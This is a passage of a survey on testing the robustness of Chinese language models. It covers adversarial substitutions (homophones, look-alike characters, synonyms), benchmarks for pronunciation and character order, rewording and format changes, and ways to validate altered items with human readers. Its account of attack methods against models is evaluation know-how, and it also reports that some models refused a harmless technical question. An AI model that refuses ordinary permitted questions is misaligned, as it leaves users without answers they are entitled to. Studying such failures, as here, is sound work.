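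Three filters were meant to preserve the meaning. The search could not change certain function words, such as "but" and "I", and it could not change the same word twice. The third filter used a sentence encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The lists for the original and altered texts had to have a cosine similarity above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

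These filters did not catch everything. In a hotel review, the masked language model replaced 没有 in 没有Wi-Fi ("There is no Wi-Fi") with 使用, giving "Use Wi-Fi". The search also changed another phrase, and the label went from negative to positive. But replacing 没有 had removed a complaint, so there was some reason to judge the review less negative. The English translation that Liu and colleagues printed under the altered review still reads "There is no WiFi", so a reader who doesn't know Chinese would not notice the change.

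The search makes such errors more likely because it selects edits that change the model's answer, and edits that change the meaning often do that. Liu and colleagues noticed that common synonyms rarely fooled the models, so successful attacks often used distant and unusual ones, such as 领奏 ("lead player in a band") for 导演 ("film director"). The items a search selects are therefore likely to be less valid than the replacements it started with.

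### What the 2023 adaptation found

Liu and colleagues tried each method on 500 online shopping reviews. They tested a Chinese version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. This version had been trained further to classify reviews, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.8%. They skipped the reviews that it got wrong, so the attack success rate is the share of correctly classified reviews whose predicted label the search changed. The search had no fixed limit on the number of edits.

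Four volunteers rated 30 altered reviews from each method for consistency and fluency, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Consistency meant how well the altered review's correct label matched the original label, and fluency meant how well the text held together.

| Method | Success without similarity filter | Success with filter | Amount of text changed, with filter | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
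| HowNet synonyms | 81.2% | 56.5% | 28% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Masked language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 29% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Homophones | 74.1% | 49.6% | 38% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Look-alikes | 43.2% | 31.0% | 37% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| All four combined | 96.0% | 87.5% | 32% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

Taken at face value, the combined method's 87.5% success rate means BERT's accuracy would fall from about 90% to about 11%. But that rate includes every altered review that passed the automatic filters, even those that people would have rated badly. The average consistency rating of 3.13 is close to the middle of the scale, and it doesn't show how many reviews were invalid. Half of them might have kept their label perfectly while the other half lost it, or all of them might have been slightly doubtful. The method also changed about a third of the text, far more than a typing error or two would.

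The homophone result is more convincing. Homophone swaps had a lower success rate, at 49.6%, but the volunteers rated them highest for both consistency and fluency. Readers can usually sound out such errors, but some swaps could still obscure the meaning. One altered review began 部好 ("department good") instead of 不好 ("not good"), both pronounced bù hǎo, and the label changed from negative to positive. A reader can still tell that the review is negative because it goes on to complain about a pungent smell and slow delivery. If the whole review had been 不好, the swap would have removed the only clear sign of the writer's opinion.

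With a threshold of 0.9, the similarity filter evidently affects some kinds of text much more than others. It cut the success rate of homophones on shopping reviews by a third, and since the volunteers saw only reviews that had passed the filter, nobody knows how many valid ones it rejected. On texts from a Chinese news site, it barely changed the success rate of the combined method, which was 98.2% without the filter and 98.0% with it.

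The news test used RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. Liu and colleagues call the task entailment, which normally means deciding whether one statement follows from another, but the labels are news topics such as sport, culture and finance. Some of these topics are hard to distinguish. In one example, a small change of wording switched the model's label for a report that China's state railway company had debts of 3.4 trillion yuan from "financial news" to "mainland China politics". The model's confidence in its original label was only 66%, and a reader could defend either one. Part of the very high success rate may come from texts like this, which had no single clear label to begin with.

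Altered texts can also serve as training data. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT on successful attacks, the combined method's success rate on shopping reviews fell from 87.5% to 60.3%. Attacks using look-alike characters had the largest relative drop, 49%, from 31.0% to 15.7%. Researchers had already developed two Chinese variants of BERT, RoCBert and RoChBert, in 2022 to withstand such edits.

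Attack success rates vary considerably, even between broadly similar studies. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues also uses the shape, sound and meaning of characters, and it succeeded in 33.2% to 65.8% of cases against BERT and RoBERTa. Its lower rate does not make it weaker than the combined method, because looser filters or more edits can raise the rate by producing worse items.

### Nine Chinese methods against ChatGPT

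BERT and RoBERTa are small models, and each of the versions above had been trained for one task. Zhang Yunting and colleagues (2025), in *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估* ("Evaluating the robustness of ChatGPT under Chinese adversarial attacks"), tested ChatGPT, a general chat model. They took texts from Chinese news and sentiment classification datasets, altered them using nine existing Chinese methods that rank words by importance, and had ChatGPT classify the results.

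The most successful of the nine methods had a success rate above 40%. In one example from the paper, replacing 价格便宜 ("the price is cheap") with the synonym 价廉 ("low-priced") made a language model label a positive product comment negative. The replacement seems valid, since 价廉 is more literary but no less favourable.

ChatGPT returns only a label, such as "positive", and no confidence score, so the usual importance ranking can't be run on it directly. *ChatGPT in Threefold* gets around this by building altered texts against a different model and reusing them on ChatGPT. These texts exploit the weaknesses of the model they were built against, so they may understate how often a search aimed at ChatGPT itself would succeed. They also put that model at a disadvantage in any comparison with ChatGPT.

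Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to turn success rates into a robustness score, called the OAD-based robustness score (ORS) after the offset average difference (OAD), a quantity they introduced. A model gets a separate ORS for each attack method. If the model returns only labels, the score depends on the attack success rate. If it also reports its confidence, the score incorporates the share of altered texts that the model misclassified with high confidence.

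The second ingredient is useful because a success rate treats all errors alike. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, BERT switched to "positive" with 56% confidence, barely above chance, after the search replaced "disappointing" with a word for utter despair. In the 部好 example, it did so with 89% confidence. Each counts as one success, but a system that sends low-confidence answers to a person might catch the first error and miss the second.

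ChatGPT's ORS was nearly 20% higher than Chinese BERT's. This does not by itself mean that ChatGPT made 20% fewer errors, since the ORS has its own scale. The ORS also cannot correct for invalid items. If an edit changes the meaning and ChatGPT changes its answer accordingly, the attack still counts as a success and lowers the score.

Zhang and colleagues also used the OAD to score the fluency of altered texts, to save the cost of human raters. *ChatGPT in Threefold* similarly uses ChatGPT to generate altered texts, classify them and help evaluate their fluency. An automatic score may be good enough to filter out garbled sentences, but it cannot establish that an item is valid, because a fluent sentence can differ in meaning from the original. For example, 他想卖车 ("He wants to sell his car") is as fluent as 他想买车 ("He wants to buy a car").

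### Whether models know how characters sound

In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) tested knowledge of pronunciation separately from the ability to use it. They first asked for the pinyin of 5,345 characters with only one pronunciation, and the models generally did better than people.

They then tested whether models could use this knowledge. In one task, they replaced characters in 1,098 common four-character idioms with common homophones, where available, and asked the model for the original idiom. For example, 人杰地灵 (which describes a place that produces outstanding people) became 仁截帝聆. Both are pronounced rén jié dì líng, but the second is nonsense and very unlikely to occur in training data, so a model can't rely on meaning or memory to connect them. Yue and colleagues also tested the two steps separately, by asking for the pinyin of the nonsense version and for the idiom that matches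 a given pinyin.

| Model | Nonsense version to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Nonsense version straight to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 97.2% | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 100% and 99.6% on the two steps separately, so going through pinyin should have given it the right idiom 99.6% of the time. When asked directly, it was right 66.4% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can take the two steps in order, which probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 did so well. Three native speakers answered a sample of the questions and got nearly all of them right.

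Context did not remove the gap. In another task, the models were given 1,684 sentences, each with a homophone pun, and had to identify the punning word and the word it stood for. GPT-4o found the punning word in 97.6% of cases but the word it stood for in only 71.2%.

*Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) tests in more detail which parts of a pronunciation models get right. A Mandarin syllable has an initial (the opening consonant, if there is one), a final (the rest of the syllable) and a tone. The paper's benchmark, PinyinBench, has 38,183 pairs of statements, one true and one false, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The true statement might be that 摆 (bǎi) and 百 (bǎi) have the same initial, final and tone, and the false one that 摆 and 白 (bái) do, when in fact they differ in tone.

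DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model in the study, chose correctly 98.4% of the time when the characters in the false statement differed in initial, final and tone. It scored 92.3% when only the initial differed and 90.7% when only the final did, but 72.7% when only the tone did. The Qwen2.5 base models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, scored between 51.1% and 55.7% on tone, hardly better than guessing. The scores are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek had to pick an option without reasoning first, while Ji and colleagues scored the Qwen models by which statement received the higher probability.

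These results seem to contradict Phun-Bench, where models wrote pinyin better than people did. This is probably because writing out a character's pinyin requires recall, while PinyinBench requires comparing two pronunciations without writing them down. Ji and colleagues found support for this in the models' internal values. Simple classifiers trained on these values could recover a character's tone quite well, so the information was present. But altering the values to push a model towards a particular tone changed its output much less than doing the same with initials and finals.

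This is a reason for testers to record whether a homophone matches the original in tone. Liu and colleagues' method mixed exact homophones, such as 不 and 部, with near ones that differ only in tone, such as 死 and 四. People hear the difference immediately, and it may affect how easily they recover the intended word, but a model that barely distinguishes tones may treat both kinds alike. A single success rate for all homophones would not show whether it does.

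### Restoring scrambled expressions

Reordering is hard to score for whole sentences, because the same words can often form several good sentences. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fixed four-character expressions, which have one accepted order. Its benchmark, OrderProbe, contains 3,543 of them in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Four characters can be arranged in 24 ways, so each expression has 23 scrambled versions, making 81,489 in total. The model has to restore the original order and explain the expression in one line.

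Most of the twelve models did poorly. Without written reasoning, Qwen-3-14B did best, restoring 31.1%, while GPT-4o restored 23.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 20.1%. Asking for a line of reasoning before the answer raised GPT-4o to 37.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 62.2%, but lowered Qwen-3-8B from 15.8% to 12.6%. The average was 25.2% for simplified Chinese and 20.3% for traditional. It was 5.7% for Korean, where the written units represent sounds and give fewer clues to meaning.

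The models often explained an expression correctly even when they failed to put it in order. This affects how to interpret the low scores, because a user who accidentally swaps two characters usually wants a question answered rather than the characters rearranged. A model that understands the meaning may well answer the question.

Phun-Bench, PinyinBench and OrderProbe therefore measure knowledge and skills that could help a model withstand a perturbation, but they do not measure robustness itself. In a robustness test, the edit leaves the task unchanged, whereas the questions in these three benchmarks are about the sound or order of the characters. A model could fail to restore 仁截帝聆 and still correctly classify a review containing it by relying on the other words. Conversely, DeepSeek-V3 had the knowledge it needed but often failed to apply it. These benchmarks are most useful for diagnosing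 a failure after a robustness test has found it.

OrderProbe includes a component called robustness, which compares performance on scrambled expressions with performance on the originals. It barely separates the models, because all twelve scored between 0.55 and 0.65, with or without reasoning, while their restoration rates ran from 12% to 62%. Another component measures how stable the quality of the explanations is across the 23 orders. It was highest for Korean because the explanations in that language were consistently poor. Models restored the fewest expressions in Korean and explained them least accurately.

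### Checking items with native readers

A tester can check whether a perturbation is valid by asking people to answer the altered item. Of the studies above, OrderProbe selected its items most thoroughly. Five native speakers of each language independently judged about 4,000 candidate expressions. They removed any that were ambiguous or could be rearranged into another established expression, deciding by majority vote and discussing disputed cases. The procedure below also uses five readers working independently, but they answer the items as a model would.

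The readers should not know the original wording, the expected answer, the model's answer or which characters the tester changed. No reader should see both versions of an item, because a reader who remembers 权利 will read 权力 as a mistake. The tester therefore needs two groups of five readers, with each group answering the originals of half the items and the altered versions of the other half. The readers should be used to the script they are reading. They also need two extra answer options, "more than one answer is possible" and "I cannot tell".

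The originals need checking too, because some are unclear even before they are edited. One review that Liu and colleagues used says that the fruit looks all right and is less red than an apple, and that the writer has not tasted it yet. BERT labelled this review positive with 54% confidence, and people might well be similarly divided. If readers don't agree on whether the original is positive, no edited version of it can be a fair test.

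The next step is to measure agreement. The usual statistic for more than two readers is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of readers who gave the same answer, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Five readers form ten pairs. All ten pairs match if the readers agree unanimously, six match if they split four to one, and four match if they split three to two. Suppose 100 reviews have two equally common labels, and readers agree unanimously on 80, split four to one on 15 and split three to two on 5. Then P is 0.91, Pₑ is 0.50 and κ is 0.82. The judges for OrderProbe reached a κ of 0.835.

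Kappa measures the readers' agreement across the whole set, so a high value doesn't show that any particular item is valid. The readers may all agree on an answer that differs from the original one, as they almost certainly would for 十元 and 千元. The tester therefore also needs a rule for single items. A reasonable rule is to keep an altered item only if at least four of the five readers give the original correct answer, which is the threshold AdvGLUE used. A simple majority would admit items that two of the five readers answered differently.

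This rule is stricter when there are more possible answers. If an edit made a review unreadable and all five readers guessed between "positive" and "negative", at least four would choose the original label 19% of the time. With four answer options, the figure would be under 2%. The "I cannot tell" option should prevent most of this guessing. For items with only two labels, a tester can also require all five readers to choose the original label, which reduces the chance to 3%.

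The tester should set the rule before running any model and apply it to every item, including those the model answered correctly. Checking only the failures would leave invalid items among the correct answers and make the model look more robust than it is. If there are too many items to check, the tester can check a random sample of each kind of perturbation, estimate how many items are invalid, and correct the score accordingly.

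An automatic search stops at the first edit that changes the model's label. If the readers reject that edit, the model has not yet had a fair test on that text. The tester should resume the search where it stopped, and count the model as having withstood the attack only when the search runs out of replacements that the readers accept.

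## Rewording questions and changing their format

Besides editing single characters and words, testers can reword a whole question, add text to it or change its format. Researchers call many of these tests robustness tests even when they intend the correct answer to change. A score that averages questions whose answer changes with ones whose answer stays the same is hard to interpret.

### Seven versions of a commonsense question

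HellaSwag is a well-known English benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation from four options. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a Chinese counterpart with 12,000 questions and then tested models on reworked questions in both languages.

For the Chinese set, Li and colleagues had Alibaba's language model Qwen-Max write short situations, such as relatives about to gather at home for the Spring Festival. The situations cover eight areas of life, including work, health and shopping, with seven subcategories each. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but its diagram shows eight areas, and 1,500 questions per area make 12,000.) Qwen-Max then wrote ten continuations for each situation, scored them, and kept one correct option and five tempting wrong ones. Human annotators cut the six options to four and made sure that only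 one was correct. This left 12,287 questions, from which Li and colleagues took 12,000.

These Chinese questions were still easier for models than the English ones, so Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the weaker wrong options. They kept a rewrite if it misled other models but was not too hard for people. They stopped after changing 2,451 questions, when models were about as accurate on the Chinese questions as on the English ones. Because Li and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two sets deliberately, the match is not evidence about the two languages.

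The robustness test starts from 1,600 of the Chinese and English questions. Qwen-Max drafted variants of seven types, and people checked them all, keeping 11,200 of 24,260. In one original question, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs it, and the correct continuation is that she lifts it over her head. The seven variants look like this:

| Variant | Reworked question | Correct answer |
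|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | A woman approaches a weightlifting bar and grasps it. What does she do next? | She lifts it, in new words |
| Reverse conversion | A lady lifts a weight over her head. What happened before? | She walked to a barbell and grabbed it |
| Causal inference | Why does she lift it? | She is exercising |
| Sentence ordering | In what order do the three sentences belong? | Walking, grabbing, lifting |
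| Scenario refinement | She changes her mind about lifting it. What does she do instead? | An option that was wrong before |
| Negative transformation | What will she not do? | The least plausible option |
| Critical testing | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout. What does she do next? | None of the options fits |

Of the seven, only the restatement keeps both the question and the answer the same, so only it tests robustness as defined earlier. In scenario refinement, negative transformation and critical testing, the answer should change, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' directional expectation tests. The remaining three are new questions that draw on the same knowledge.

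Li and colleagues tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did best on the variants, but its accuracy fell from 90.0% on the original questions to 76.1%. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 71.4% to 51.3%. People scored about 96% on the originals and 97% on the variants.

Very little of this loss came from restatement. For almost all the models, more than half came from negative transformation and scenario refinement. Average accuracy on the negated questions was only 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must have favored the plausible continuations as if the word "not" were missing. The scoring method may have contributed to this. Li and colleagues calculated which option each open model rated as the most probable continuation, rather than asking it for an answer. Closed models such as GPT-4o had to write an answer, so the gap between open and closed models is hard to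 interpret.

Some variants may also have doubtful answer keys. In the paper's example of scenario refinement, a lady decides not to lift a barbell, and the answer marked correct is that she "swings and lands in her arms". Another option, that she pulls the barbell forward, makes more sense. The high human scores suggest that most items are better than this one.

Li and colleagues also report how often a model answered both an original and its variant correctly, which they regard as a sign of genuine understanding. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-72B did so 39.6% of the time. It answered 70.9% of the originals and 54.8% of the variants correctly, so it would get both right 38.8% of the time if the two results were independent. On average, success on an original therefore barely predicts success on its variants, probably because opposite effects cancel out. A model that always picks the same continuation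 does well on the restatement and badly on the negation.

The paper's main tables give separate Chinese and English results for 29 models. All but two small Chinese models lost less accuracy in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o lost 9.4 points in Chinese and 18.5 in English, and Llama3-70B lost 17.1 in Chinese and 31.2 in English. This contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that models are most robust in the language they were trained on most. However, the Chinese variants may have been easier, since all 29 models scored higher on them than on the English ones.

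### Rewording exam questions

Rewording lowered accuracy much more in a test based on M3KE, a collection of 20,477 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams ranging from primary school to college level. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rephrase every question and left the options unchanged. They shuffled only the options in a second test and did both in a third. The correct answer should stay the same, although its letter may change. The table shows average accuracy across the study's four subject groups, with each group weighted equally.

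| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from shuffling | Loss from rewording | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 31.8% | 2.4 points | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 48.3% | 0.4 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 50.6% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| InternLM-7B | 53.7% | 3.0 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3% | 6.0 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 54.0% | 3.7 | 14.9 | 16.7 |

Every model except ChatGLM1 lost at least 10 points when GPT-4 reworded the questions. ChatGLM1's score had little room to fall because it was not far above chance.

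One possible explanation is that the models had seen the exam questions in training and relied on their exact wording. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they gave the three ChatGLM models part of an item to complete. The later versions reproduced more of the rest, and they had also lost more accuracy from rewording. But when the researchers showed the models only the answer options, without the questions, all six scored between about 24% and 31%. The models had therefore not simply memorised which option was correct, though they may still have remembered some questions.

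Faulty rewrites may also explain some of the loss. The answer to an exam question can depend on one technical term, a number or the word "not", and a rewrite that drops it no longer has the same answer. Liu and colleagues don't mention having people check GPT-4's rewrites. However, if a model can only guess when a rewrite is invalid, about half of the rewrites would have to be invalid to explain Qwen-7B's loss. That seems unlikely for plain rephrasing by a strong model, so at least part of the effect is probably real. In HellaSwag-Pro, where people checked the restatements, rewording did little harm, but those questions were about everyday situations and didn't depend on precise terms.

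### Questions from a specialised field

Rewording a technical question without changing its answer requires knowledge of the field. For *An Empirical Study on Large Language Models in Accuracy and Robustness*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,200 questions from vocational exams, training guides and official standards, 150 for each of eight Chinese industries such as mining, steel and textiles. They produced 12,431 variants by changing the questions in eight ways.

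The study used metamorphic testing, which works like CheckList's invariance and directional expectation tests. The robustness score is the share of variants on which the model gives the same answer as it gave to the original question. The scores below include only questions the model first answered correctly. The last column is the simple average of the eight Chinese models' scores.

| Change | Example | GPT-4 | Chinese models |
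|---|---|---|---|
| Technical synonym | USB → U盘 | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| Industry named first | "In the steel industry, ..." | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| Number of decimals | 3.7 m → 3.70 m | 89.2% | 72.4% |
| Law mentioned first | "Considering this law, ..." | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| Unit of measurement | 100 cm → 1 m | 86.7% | 63.5% |
| Reversed logic | "should" → "should not" | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Extra irrelevant option | A–D → A–E | 85.9% | 69.1% |
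| Option order | A and B swapped | 78.7% | 56.9% |

These models date from 2023, and the most accurate, GPT-4, scored only 0.59 on the original questions, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The choice of changes is still instructive, because several can alter a question's meaning. U盘 means a USB stick, so it can replace "USB" only where the question is about a stick. An engineer may read 3.70 m as a more precise measurement than 3.7 m, which doesn't matter in a question about the minimum width of a passage but could in one about tolerances. The scores for units also appear to come from very few questions, since several are simple fractions such as 1/3 and 11/12.

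Reversing a statement's logic, unlike rewording it, normally changes the correct answer. For example, if "You should touch it" is false, "You should not touch it" is normally true. The study nevertheless defines robustness as keeping the same answer and lists reversed logic among its equivalent variants. Either the scoring allowed for the reversal, although the definition doesn't mention it, or it penalised models for correctly changing their answers.

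The study also shows how excluding refusals from scores can hide failures. Some Chinese models refused to answer a true-or-false question about amplifiers that began by citing a national safety standard. When the researchers deleted the citation, the models answered. The irrelevant opening had therefore stopped them from answering, which is a robustness failure for the user, but the industrial study left such refusals out of its scores.

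### Adding text that should make no difference

*AntIF* (Luo, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a paper in Chinese from the CCL conference, is entirely about irrelevant additions. It leaves the question and its background text unchanged and adds distracting text after the background. The correct answer is supposed to stay the same. All the test items are in English, however, so the paper offers a method for Chinese testers but no results for Chinese.

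The additions are of four kinds:

- spelling: a term that looks like one in the question, as "desert" looks like "dessert";
- type: another thing of the same sort, such as a BMW with rear-wheel drive in a question about whether a Mercedes has front-wheel drive;
- false claims: a plausible but untrue statement;
- numbers: irrelevant figures, such as four standing passengers in a sum about how many people are on a bus.

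Luo and colleagues used four language-model agents to produce questions with distracting text added. The first, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote the text. The other three ran on GPT-4. One checked that the text was of the right kind and did not reveal the answer, one answered the question with the text added, and one compared that answer with the original answer. If the two answers matched, the item stayed in the set.

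This last step shows that at least one strong model can still answer correctly, but it favours items that are easy for GPT-4 and doesn't establish how people would answer. The false claims need the most care, because a reader who is supposed to rely on the text may reasonably believe them.

The finished set has 4,955 items, of which 1,321 are arithmetic problems and the rest cover general knowledge, science, medicine and law. On the arithmetic problems, seven open models lost an average of 22.8 percentage points when the text contained irrelevant numbers. They lost about 12 points with similar things, 10 with false claims and 7 with similar spellings. Across the four kinds, the two models with at least 70 billion parameters lost about 9 points on average, and the five smaller models lost about 14.

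The effects of the distractions were not additive. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 81.5% to 58.5% with all four kinds at once, but it fell to 60.1% with irrelevant numbers alone. A test that reported only the combined result would not show that irrelevant numbers alone can cause nearly all of the drop.

Small models were most vulnerable on medical questions. After a distraction, Gemma-2B got wrong between 52% and 56% of the medical questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the kind of distraction. Some of these errors might have happened anyway, so Luo and colleagues checked by asking another model, Mistral-7B, the same questions five times without any distraction. Distractions made it wrong on an average of 27% of the questions it had answered correctly all five times. The figure was 53% for questions where its answers had varied, but some of those answers would have changed on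 a sixth attempt even without a distraction.

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on questions with irrelevant numbers only from 47.6% to 48.4%. Training worked better. After Luo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on similar distractions, its accuracy rose by an average of 17% on questions with distractions and did not fall on those without.

A Chinese version could reuse the other three kinds after translation, but not the spelling pairs. "Desert" and "dessert" are 沙漠 and 甜点 in Chinese, which neither look nor sound alike. The tester would need new pairs, such as names that are pronounced the same or differ only by one similar-looking character.

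### Which format changes are harmless

Format perturbations seem safer than rewording because they leave the words alone. Each kind can still go wrong, as these examples show:

| Format change | Harmless example | When it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 巴黎 (Paris) moves from A to C | Another option reads "both A and B" |
| Prompt template | "Answer the question" becomes "Choose the correct option" | The new instruction allows several answers |
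| Punctuation width | ？ becomes ? | The text contains program code, where （ cannot replace ( |
| Spacing | 法国 的 首都 是 | A space in 乒乓球 拍卖完了 rules out the reading about table-tennis bats |
| Script | 头发 ("hair") becomes 頭髮 | Conversion software produces 頭發, which is wrong |
| Structured layout | The question appears in JSON, a standard format for data | The model also answers in JSON and the scorer can't read it |

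### Option order

The results of the two Chinese studies of option order seem to conflict. In the M3KE study, shuffling the options lowered the models' accuracy by between 0.4 and 6 points. In the industrial study, changing the order led the Chinese models to change 43% of the answers they had first got right, and even GPT-4 changed 21%.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. The M3KE study compared total accuracy before and after, so an answer that went from wrong to right offset one that went from right to wrong. The industrial study looked only at answers that were initially right. A model that guessed blindly among four options would score 25% before and after shuffling and appear perfectly robust by the M3KE method, but it would keep only a quarter of its correct answers by the industrial method. The Chinese models of 2023 and 2024 were probably guessing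 on many exam questions, so a small change in total accuracy could hide many changed answers.

### Prompt templates

A prompt template is the fixed wording around each question. HellaSwag-Pro compares several templates, but averaging the individual models' scores shows that the labels in its results table are swapped. With the labels corrected, the 17 open Chinese models averaged 49% on the Chinese variants when given the plain question, and 71% when the prompt included three worked examples and told them to reason in writing first.

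Chinese models scored almost the same on Chinese questions whether the prompt asked for this reasoning in Chinese (71.0%) or English (70.9%). On English questions, they scored 52% when they reasoned in Chinese and 68% in English. This undermines the paper's claim that models do best with prompts in their native language. Performance seems to depend on whether the language of the reasoning suits the question.

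*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compared prompts, using 2,607 questions about expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. For example, 踢球 normally means "to play football", but in Singapore and Malaysia it can also mean Milo, a chocolate drink. Giving the model the role of an expert improved accuracy in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, with average gains of 1.1 to 3.9 points depending on the region. A prompt with set reasoning steps helped in only 14 of the 25.

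The correct answers stayed the same in both studies, but the researchers wrote these prompts to improve performance. The gains therefore show that a template can change the score considerably, but not how a model would perform with two equally good templates that differ only in wording.

### Simplified and traditional characters

Altıntaş and colleagues changed simplified characters to traditional ones. RegioZH includes the opposite change, because its questions from Hong Kong and Taiwan were originally in traditional characters. Converting questions between scripts had little effect overall. But when Zheng and colleagues converted these questions to simplified characters, performance fell substantially on those from Hong Kong and rose slightly on those from Taiwan.

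The difference probably comes from the language of the questions. Many of the Hong Kong questions are in written Cantonese, which has its own vocabulary and grammar and usually uses traditional characters. Converting it to simplified characters produces a combination that a model will rarely have been trained on, and removes a clue that the text comes from Hong Kong. A tester who reported only the overall result would conclude that script hardly matters.

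Conversion can also introduce errors. The simplified character 发 corresponds to two traditional ones, 發 ("to send out") and 髮 ("hair"), so the converter has to select the right one. Converting from traditional to simplified merges the two, so a sentence can lose a distinction the original made. Script conversion also leaves regional vocabulary unchanged. The word for software is 软件 on the mainland and 軟體 in Taiwan, so converting 软件 to 軟件 gives the right characters but not the usual word in Taiwan.

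### Structured layouts

The broadest recent test of format changes comes from the American software company ServiceNow. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on four office tasks, such as summarising a support case and answering questions from documents. Their changes fall into five categories:

- general changes, such as whitespace, punctuation, spelling and paraphrase;
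- the position of instructions and other material in the prompt;
- the format of the answer, such as JSON, XML or YAML;
- translation of the whole task into another language;
- mismatched languages, such as a German document with a request for a French answer.

The benchmark includes no Chinese, and Bogavelli and colleagues list this among its limitations. It covers Japanese, English and six other European languages, two of them in two regional varieties each.

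The content of the answer should stay the same under all these changes, even when its language or format does not. GPT-4.1 compared each new answer with the original and, if the content differed, rated the quality of both. The robustness score is

score = 1 − (share of pairs that differ in content) × (share of those pairs that also differ in quality)

If 50 of 100 pairs differ in content and 15 of those also differ in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. An improvement in quality lowers the score as much as a decline does, so the score measures stability, not whether the answers got worse.

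Bogavelli and colleagues also ran the same prompt twice. The average score was 94.3 out of 100, so random variation could account for almost six points of every loss. The average was 85.5 for general changes, 84.0 for answer formats, 82.1 for mismatched languages, 79.2 for translation and 76.3 for position. These averages include some severe failures. Ministral 3 8B scored 96.3 when it had to answer in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists, but only 58.0 in YAML. Gemma 3 12B could not produce valid XML at all. GPT 5.2 scored between 90 and 92 in all five formats.

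These results concern the format in which a model must answer. They do not show whether it can read a question in an unusual layout, which a robustness test of the input would measure. The results for Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, also offer little guidance. Among answers whose content changed after translation, quality changed most often in Japanese (44.32%), but the rate for Dutch was almost the same (44.31%).

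### Punctuation and spacing

Chinese punctuation marks normally take up the width of a full character, while English ones are narrower. The question marks ？ and ? look similar but have different character codes, and people easily mix them when they switch between Chinese and English while typing. Text copied from a document may also contain stray spaces.

None of the Chinese studies described above isolates the effect of punctuation width, ordinary spaces or structured input layouts, though others may have done so. The closest result comes from Altıntaş and colleagues, who found that zero-width characters caused almost no drop in performance on easy Chinese questions. Visible spaces differ from zero-width characters because they may suggest a word boundary where there is none.

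English results do not clearly indicate what to expect in Chinese. Bogavelli and colleagues found that general changes were the least harmful of their five categories, but that category also includes spelling, paraphrase and tone. *Brittlebench* (2026), which uses six English multiple-choice benchmarks, found that changes to the surface form of the text had the largest effect. The two studies differ in their tasks and scoring, and probably in what they count as a surface change.

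Shared definitions would make such results easier to compare. *perturber* (2026) describes a software tool for this purpose, with 68 standard perturbations in 11 families and a check on how well each preserves meaning. It also cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. Testers working in Chinese would need to add definitions for changes that English lacks, such as changes to punctuation width and script. For spacing, they would need to specify whether spaces can go anywhere or only between words, since spaces between words (法国 的 首都 是) help the reader find the words, while spaces inside them (法 国的首 都是) make them harder to find.

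## Testing with sentences that have more than one reading

In the tests described so far, ambiguous sentences are faults that testers have to find and remove. Testers can also use them on purpose to check whether a model notices that a question has more than one possible answer. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who tells a shopping assistant to return "the phone and computer accessories". The customer may want to return a phone, or only phone accessories. An assistant that picks a reading without asking may send back the wrong items.

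### What a model can do with an ambiguous sentence

The phrase 保护主人的猫 means either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". A tester can build several tasks on it:

| Task | What the model has to do | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say whether the phrase is ambiguous | Yes |
| Comparison | Pick the more ambiguous of this phrase and 打扫主人的房间 ("clean the owner's room") | This phrase |
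| Listing | Give every meaning | Both meanings |
| Inference | Judge the claim "The cat protects somebody" | True on one reading, undecided on the other |
| Repeated translation | Translate the phrase into English many times | Both meanings turn up |

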